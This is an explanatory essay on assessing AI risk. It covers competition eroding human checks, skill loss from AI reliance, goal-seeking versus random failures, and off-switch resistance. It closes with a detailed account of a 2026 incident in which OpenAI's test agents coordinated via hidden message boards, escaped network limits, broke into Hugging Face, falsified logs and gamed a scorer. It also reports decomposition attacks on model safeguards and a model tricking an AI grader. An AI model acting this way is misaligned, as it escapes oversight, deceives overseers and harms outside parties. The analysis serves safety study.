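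They also disagreed about culture. The critic expected people to steer it through their spending, because companies make what customers will pay for. Kulveit answered that culture determines what people want to buy. He observed that anonymous social media accounts run by people with very little money can influence the opinions of Elon Musk, the world's richest man, so being rich doesn't guarantee control over what one thinks. The critic replied that humans would own the AI systems that produce the culture, and that ideas that badly harmed their believers would also reduce the believers' influence.

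In his most important reply, Kulveit says he expects a government's AI to be faithful to the government as an institution, not to the person at the top, who may then do little more than sign what the system produces. If the AI served the president personally, a republic would have turned into something like a dictatorship. The critic asked why leaders wouldn't foresee this loss of control and change the system's instructions. A personal dictator presumably could, but in a democracy, laws and courts are designed to stop leaders from bending institutions to their own wishes, and they could also stop a leader from changing what the AI is for.

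The critic also tried to build a better case than the paper's own. His version has about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. The AI systems don't seek power but aren't fully faithful either, and they spend more than 99% of the resources they control on things of no value to people. Owners who refuse to use them fall behind. The rest adopt beliefs that excuse what they are doing, and prefer assistants that don't mention it. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely.

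### Does competition force anyone's hand?

Even honest advice may not help competitors avoid a bad outcome. Suppose that two companies each make $10 million a year while their staff check the decisions of their AI systems. If only one company stops checking, it makes $14 million and the other makes $4 million. If both stop, they make $8 million each. An honest adviser has to tell each owner that stopping pays better whatever the other does, since 14 is more than 10 and 8 is more than 4. If both owners take the advice, each company makes $2 million a year less than before, and nobody checks the AI systems' decisions.

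Either owner could bring back the checks tomorrow, but would lose money by doing it alone. The villagers who could stop a wildfire only by demolishing their own houses faced a similar choice, but here each owner would lose less if the other acted too.

The critic's answer is that such contests repeat, which makes cooperation possible. Suppose that each owner knows that if she stops checking, her rival will stop too and never start again. She gains $4 million in the first year and loses $2 million in every later year. If δ (delta) is how much she values a dollar next year compared with a dollar now, cheating doesn't pay as long as:

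4 ≤ 2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + … = 2δ/(1 − δ)

This is true when δ is at least 2/3, a condition that a stable company should easily meet. But an owner who expects to go bankrupt this year, or to drive her rival out of business, will care much less about later years. Each owner must also be able to see whether the other is still checking, which is harder with hundreds of companies than with two.

A law requiring every company to keep the checks would remove the advantage of dropping them. Kulveit and colleagues support such rules but expect them to be stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it. No world government exists to impose such a rule on countries. The critic thinks only a few states and companies would have to agree, and that AI would help them do so. One of Kulveit's co-authors suspects smarter negotiators might only find cleverer ways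 to hold out for a better deal. Another thinks some leaders would knowingly let their AI take over in exchange for a century of wealth and power first.

Competition therefore puts pressure on people but still leaves them a choice. The strength of the pressure depends on how many competitors there are, how much they gain by going first, and whether they can watch each other. None of these accounts measures the pressure in any real industry.

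### Evidence of reliance and lost skill

The best-known measurement of what happens to some people who rely on AI comes from colonoscopies, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done *without* AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

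The drop of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so it is probably not due to chance. But the researchers did not assign examinations at random, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between the two periods. The study also can't show whether the doctors had lost a skill or were just paying less attention, which they might correct within days. If the effect is real, it fits Dennett's example of a doctor with a diagnostic program. Patients may do better while the AI is on, but the hospital has more to lose by switching it off.

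Randomized experiments give clearer evidence about learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some of nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary-school students a chatbot for mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those without one, but 17% worse in a later exam that they took without it. A version designed to give hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127%, and students who used it did about as well in the exam as those who had practiced without a chatbot. In a smaller experiment, published by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin in 2026, 52 software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one.

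These two experiments covered short periods and measured people's failure to acquire skills, not the loss of skills they already had. The Turkish result suggests that the harm depends on the product's design, so a school could avoid much of it by choosing the version that gives hints. Students may not choose that version for themselves.

In a 2026 study, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, used an automated method to examine about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for signs that the chatbot might distort users' beliefs, replace users' own value judgments, or lead users to act against their values. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300, for distorted value judgments in one in 2,100, and for distorted actions in one in 6,000. Milder cases appeared in roughly one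 in 50 to one in 70 conversations.

Users tended to rate these conversations more highly than others. That counts against the critic's hope that people will insist on truthful assistants, because a company that trains its chatbot on users' ratings could unintentionally make the problem worse. But the study mostly measured potential harm. Sharma and colleagues could not see what people did after the conversations, and someone who asks a chatbot what to do may ignore the answer. The figures also cover only the users of one product.

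All four studies are about individuals. A society where many doctors have become worse at unaided colonoscopy could still decide, through its hospitals and parliament, how much AI to use. To show that a society had lost control, researchers would need evidence that people wanted to reverse a change and that their institutions could no longer do so, or could do so only with sacrifices people wouldn't accept.

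Kulveit and colleagues suggest measurements at that level, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the share of GDP that goes to AI, and how hard laws are for people to understand. The measurement with a long record is labour's share of American GDP, which they say has stayed near 60% for over a century. This suggests that the economic part of the process had not gone far when they wrote. The steady share is less reassuring about the future, because in their simplified model of automation, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do everything.

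## Where goals change a risk assessment

A system without goals can do people great harm, and they can lose control of it. Anyone protecting people from a system still needs to know whether it has goals, because a system with a goal can respond to a defence by finding a way around it. Stronger shutters on the front of a shop make the next burglar more likely to break in at the back, but they don't make the next storm any more likely to come in there.

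### Three locks

Suppose a door has three combination locks with 1,000 settings each and opens only when all three are right. If a faulty motor keeps spinning the dials at random, each trial has a one-in-a-billion chance of opening the door. A thief who can hear each lock click open can solve them one at a time, which takes at most 3,000 trials and about 1,500 on average.

Her goal seems to make her hundreds of thousands of times faster than the motor, but nearly all of the advantage comes from the clicks. Without them, she would learn nothing until the whole door opened. She would then need about 500 million trials on average, even if she never tried the same combination twice. The motor, on the other hand, would do almost as well as the thief if each dial jammed on reaching its correct setting. With three dials spinning, one of them jams after about 333 trials on average. The next takes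 about 500 more, and the last about 1,000:

1,000/3 + 1,000/2 + 1,000 ≈ 1,833

| Average number of trials | Success on one lock shows or lasts | Only the whole combination counts |
|---|---|---|
| Thief | about 1,500 | about 500 million |
| Random motor | about 1,800 | about 1 billion |

Keeping partial successes therefore cuts the number of trials by a factor of more than 300,000, while having a goal cuts it by at most a factor of two. The goal starts to matter when the owner responds. If the owner bricks up the door, the thief tries a window, while the motor keeps spinning the dials.

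### Adaptation without a goal

Natural selection shows how far a process can get without a goal. Mutations occur by chance when bacteria multiply, and an antibiotic kills most of the bacteria that lack a useful one. A mutation that gives even slight protection stays in the population, and later mutations add to it. In 2016 Michael Baym, Roy Kishony and colleagues published an experiment with a dish more than a metre long, in which successive bands held increasing doses of an antibiotic. The bacteria stopped at the edge of each band until a mutant appeared that could live there. Within two weeks, some were growing at doses at least 1,000 times higher than their ancestors could survive.

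Treating a population of bacteria as if it had the goal of surviving leads to bad predictions. The population changes when its circumstances do, but selection favours whatever leaves more offspring now and can't prepare the bacteria for a drug they haven't met. Doctors exploit this weakness when they treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once. A bacterium that resists one drug still dies from the others, so it would need several rare mutations together to survive. A motor turning the dials of a lock has the same problem if the dials don't jam at the right numbers, because it must then get them all right at once. A thief, whose goal is to get the lock open, could give up on the dials and bribe the locksmith.

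Adaptive search, a process that varies what it does and keeps what works, defeats defences designed for random failures. Goals matter because they often come with adaptive search and improve on it. An agent with a goal can accept a loss now for a later gain, and it can study a defence before touching it. Someone who isn't sure whether a system has goals can still learn a lot from what it did the last time a defence obstructed it.

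### Estimating likelihood

Engineers often estimate the chance of an accident with a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of failures would cause it. A hospital with a backup generator loses power only if the grid and the generator fail at the same time. If the grid fails on 1% of days, the generator is out of order on 2%, and the two failures are independent, the hospital loses power on 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 of days, or one day in 5,000.

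If a hospital's backup generator is out of order one day in 50, the hospital is exposed on those days to an attacker who can cut the grid. An attacker who knows when the generator is out of order would deliberately choose one of them. Ordinary hazards can also make the grid and the generator fail together, as when a flood reaches both the power line and the generator, but engineers can often estimate this risk from past floods.

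Several American methods for protecting infrastructure against terrorists multiply the threat (the probability of an attack), the vulnerability (the probability that it succeeds) and the consequence (the harm if it does). In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) argued that such formulas can direct money to the wrong places.

Suppose a successful attack would do 100 units of harm at a dam and 90 at a railway station, and an attack on either would succeed half the time. Analysts think the dam is the target with probability 0.8 and the station with probability 0.2. The defender can lower the probability of success by at most 0.4 in total, at one site or split between both.

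| Plan | Expected harm by the formula | Expected harm if the attacker picks the better target |
|---|---|---|
| No new protection | 49 | 50 |
| Everything at the dam | 17 | 45 |
| Half at each | 29.4 | 30 |

The formula puts all the money at the dam because it treats the 0.8 as fixed, but an attacker who notices the new guards goes to the station instead. Cox, quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, proposes instead that the defender predict the attacker's best response to each plan and choose with those responses in mind, which here means splitting the money.

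In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) argued that using conventional risk assessment methods on terrorists is unjustified in general, because terrorists can research their options before deciding what to do. Defenders of these methods suggested that intelligence analysts could allow for what terrorists know when estimating the probability of an attack. Brown and Cox replied that this may be "worse than useless" when the attacker knows something that the analysts don't. For example, an attacker may have learned that a guard at the station secretly sleeps every night, which analysts can't discover from general expertise about terrorists.

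Predicting the attacker's best response works only if the defender knows roughly what the attacker wants. People usually have some idea of what a terrorist group wants, but they may know much less about what a new AI system will pursue when it gets stuck.

### Accidents as inadequate control

The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed an approach that applies whether or not anyone intends harm. In her 2011 book *Engineering a Safer World*, she treats accidents as the result of inadequate control rather than as chains of broken parts. Analysts first decide which losses to prevent. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, with the commands each one gives and the feedback it gets. For each command, they ask whether harm could follow if the controller failed to give it, gave it when it shouldn't, gave it at the wrong time, or stopped it too soon or too late. Finally, they look for what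 might cause each of these errors.

In the 2003 blackout, the operators' alarms had stalled, so they did not give the necessary command to cut off customers around Cleveland. A saboteur who silenced the alarms would have caused the same problem. Leveson's method would find the weakness in both cases, and in 2014 she and William Young proposed using it for security as well as safety.

The right remedy can depend on whether the danger comes from a fault or an adversary. A second alarm system is a good defence against faults. If each system is out of order on one day in 100, independently of the other, both are out on only one day in 10,000. But a saboteur who knows about both will disable both, and if they run the same software, disabling the second may take hardly any extra work. Against an adversary, backups need to differ from each other, and it helps to change them from time to time.

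### What a system can do and what it will do

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier thinks people worry too much about what controls a dangerous machine. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) imagined a small, cheap drone that can kill people and that anyone can make on a 3-D printer. In one scenario, teenagers or terrorists send out swarms of these drones, and in another, an AI program does. Lanier saw no important difference between the two, because he thought the danger lay in "the actuator", the part through which a system acts on the physical world. If there were enough drones, even a random process could guide them. He thought fear of AI let technologists avoid the uncomfortable political problem of how a society can stop people from doing harm with such devices.

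Lanier's comparison is a good argument for limiting what machines can physically do. A ban on printing the drones would protect people from teenagers and programs alike, and nobody would have to settle whether the program had goals. But Lanier compares the scenarios when the drones are already in the air. The scenarios would differ if the police seized the printers. A random process would stop, but terrorists would look for other printers, and so might a capable program. Lanier also dismissed the AI scenario partly because no program in 2014 was good enough to carry it out, and a judgment like that needs regular review.

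The main argument for expecting resistance from a program comes from the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. Eshelman and Derrick (2015), in *Relying on the Kindness of Machines?*, an article in an American military journal, quote his claim that a goal-driven system without special precautions "will resist being turned off", copy itself to other machines and acquire resources. Nobody has to program these aims into it, because almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that is running and has plenty of resources. Systems with very different goals therefore have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, which is known as instrumental convergence.

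Suppose a program will finish its task with probability 0.9 if it keeps running and can't finish if someone switches it off. If it always picks the action most likely to succeed, and can disable its off switch without lowering its chance of finishing, it will do so whenever it calculates that someone might use the switch. This is true whether the task is curing a disease or sorting photographs.

A program with a goal will resist being switched off only if it can recognise that a switch exists, has some way of interfering with it, and has a goal that gives it no reason to leave the switch alone. A thermostat never resists because it doesn't meet the first two conditions. Designers can try to prevent the third, for example by counting a safe stop as a success. Even so, a goal makes an off switch less reliable as the only safeguard. A switch that works on a runaway motor today will probably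 work tomorrow, but a program that can plan might behave differently once it has learned about the switch.

### Tools, agents and services

People could avoid much of this danger by building only tools, which are programs that answer questions and leave the decisions to someone else. In 2016 the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that tools tend to become agents because agents are more useful. A program that recommends share trades must wait for a person to approve them, so a rival who lets the program trade by itself will be faster. Branwen also argued that agents learn faster because they can choose which data to study or which experiment to run next. Someone who only wanted a better tool would therefore have a reason to make it more like an agent.

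In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler expected people to get very capable AI in the form of many services, each with a limited task. To build a bridge, an engineer might ask one service to propose designs, another to look for faults and a third to estimate the cost. None of them would need a goal that outlasted the job. Drexler accepted that people could build agents with broad, lasting goals, but argued that they could get the benefits of advanced AI without doing so.

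Gwern's forecast has held up well so far. In early 2025, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues) named five large companies that were racing to build agents. Drexler could reply that most of these agents still get limited tasks, so the risk depends on whether they stay within those tasks. The two accounts also overlap, because several services working together may behave like one agent. The paper gives the example of separate programs that plan research, predict the properties of molecules and make chemicals. Together they could design and test dangerous compounds far beyond what any of them could manage alone.

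### When AI agents work together

Hammond and colleagues sort failures among AI agents into three kinds. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that should compete or check each other may collude. Making each agent faithful to its owner doesn't prevent all of these failures, because owners can have conflicting interests, and even agents with very similar goals can cause a disaster together.

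Ordinary hazard analysis is useful for some of these risks. One agent can pass its mistake on to others, much as an overloaded power line passes its load to neighbouring lines, and agents built on the same model may all fail at once. Assessors could use failure rates and maps of which agents depend on which. But agents can also combine their abilities to get past a safeguard. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Jones and others in which a person wanted AI models to write deliberately insecure code. Individual models succeeded less than 3% of the time. When the researchers gave the hard but innocent parts to a capable model with strict safeguards and the rest to a weaker model with few, the success rate rose to 43%. Assessors who tested each model alone would have greatly underestimated the danger.

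Using one AI model to supervise another is a form of redundancy that can fail in a similar way. Hammond and colleagues trained a small language model on documents that mentioned tricks for manipulating such models, then asked it to write film reviews that would score highly. When told that another model would score the reviews, it tried to trick the scorer in 4% of cases, though nobody had told it to cheat. When told that a person would score them, it never did. The rate was low and the model was weak, but a random fault would not depend on who scored the reviews.

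They also used Dennett's intentional stance to consider whether a group could have a goal that none of its members has. A termite colony, for example, seems to have the goal of building a mound, though no single termite does. They called the prospect of dangerous group goals speculative and knew of no example among advanced AI agents, but a possible example appeared seventeen months later.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

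In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published an account of the incident, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August, and METR published its own, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the same day. METR's investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and used AI to analyse most of the records, so some of their figures are rough. Below, words such as "expected" and "wanted" describe the agents from Dennett's intentional stance and don't imply that the agents have feelings.

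The test measured how well the agents could hack by having each one break into a practice program and bring back a piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without Internet access, under weaker safeguards than its public products have. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models, and METR found that agents often began looking for ways to cheat after getting an impossible task.

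Some of the agents found a way to leave messages for each other, and by 13 July about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to produce the required data without doing the tasks, but they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained it, so they looked for information about the scorer. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, hoping to find it there. OpenAI's scorer didn't make this check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

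An assessment that treated OpenAI's barriers as parts that fail at random would have been badly wrong. The agents linked several previously unknown flaws, none of which was likely to do much harm by chance. Hundreds of agents were working on the same barriers, and when one found a flaw, it could tell that it had made progress and post the discovery for the others.

The incident also shows why recovery is harder when something is searching for a way past the defences. Repairing the damage is usually enough after a storm, but OpenAI could repair everything it knew about and still face the same problem a few days later. An earlier message board had existed since May. In early July, after heavy activity by agents brought down a shared service, OpenAI's security team blocked a known route, removed exposed passwords and keys, and rebuilt the service, which erased the board. By 8 July, agents in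 the new round of tests had set up another board and found another way onto the Internet. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, but agents then turned to OpenAI's own systems and gained full control of a research cluster by 19 July.

OpenAI also couldn't fully trust the records of its own test. Engineers who test a bridge may misread their instruments, but the bridge doesn't alter the readings. In OpenAI's test, METR found that agents had falsified part of the record of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All the cases it noticed were small trials, and the falsifications were mostly aimed at deceiving the automatic scorer rather than people. But METR couldn't rule out having missed more sophisticated cases.

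### Whose goal was it?

The simplest explanation is that individual agents had the goal of getting a passing score. This predicts much of what they did, including that they kept going when honest methods failed. METR had an AI program label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It labeled 97 as looking for information about the scorer or access to it, though the investigators did not check these labels closely.

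In METR's evidence, agents often noted that the attack was outside their task, and some wondered whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the AI was just completing a task and didn't know it was hacking. METR's evidence contradicts the claim that it didn't know.

If the agents themselves had the goal, prevention has to start with training. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat by probing the system around a task became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced them. It now rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, which also gives them less reason to resist being switched off. Such remedies depend on knowing where the behaviour came from. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to investigate what "motives" drove the agents in serious incidents and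 how training produced those motives.

But some agents gave up their own chance of a passing score to help the others, volunteering for experiments that could wreck their own tasks. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." This suggests that the group had a goal, which was to find a general way to cheat the scorer. Agents divided the work, and one handed out hundreds of assignments. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, as if another agent could give it permission.

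The group was far from unified. Agents got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. Some refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data. A group goal isn't needed to explain the sacrifices either, since each agent may have wanted both to pass its own task and to help other agents.

Interfering with the group's members would be a better test. Something like this happened early on 12 July, when many agents stopped at once for reasons METR couldn't determine. They included all eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. A group with a robust goal should have replaced them, but the attack dwindled. This proves little, though, because so many ordinary agents stopped at the same time. The best reading is probably that many of the agents shared a goal for a few days, and that the group as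 a whole was at most a weak and temporary agent.

Even a weak group goal affects prevention, because testing or retraining agents one at a time could miss it. Developers need to test agents in groups, keep separate tasks apart, and teach agents to distrust instructions from others that have no authority over them. OpenAI says it is building training exercises to teach this distrust. The incident counts against Drexler's later suggestion, which Hammond and colleagues discuss, that restricting how AI systems communicate could prevent collusion fairly easily. OpenAI had imposed such a restriction, and the agents got around it. Wiping the first message board didn't remove the problem either. As far as the reports show, agents in the new tests started again without the old messages, which suggests that the tendency lay in the model and not only in the group.

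A third answer is that we can explain the incident without settling whether anything had a goal. An investigator following Leveson's approach would ask why OpenAI's controls were inadequate. A team at OpenAI had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the Internet in late May, but the leaders who handled the trouble in early July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Programs that monitor agents' written reasoning were not running during these tests. OpenAI estimates, with the benefit of hindsight, that its current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI also found that models were over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems when they ran with the instructions and software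 that public users get.

These failures would have mattered even if a simple fault had caused the trouble, and fixing them doesn't require a theory of what the agents wanted. But anyone who ignored the agents' goals would probably have expected the early July repairs to hold. Better control and better training are therefore both necessary, and OpenAI's changes include them.

Lanier's advice holds up fairly well here. Agents with no possible route to the Internet could not have broken into another company, whatever their goals. But OpenAI thought it had already cut them off, and the agents found routes it didn't know about. As a system gets better at searching, people can be less sure they have listed everything it can do.

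Goals also make it harder to assign responsibility. When a burglar breaks in, the law mainly blames the burglar, but nobody can usefully fine or imprison an AI agent. Hammond and colleagues point out that people are often liable only if they failed to take reasonable care. If neither the developer nor the user intended the harm or should have expected it, neither may be liable. When several companies' agents cause harm together, a court also has to divide the blame, though existing law can hold each responsible party liable for the whole loss. Much depends on what a developer should have expected, and any developer that runs a similar test after July 2026 will find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.
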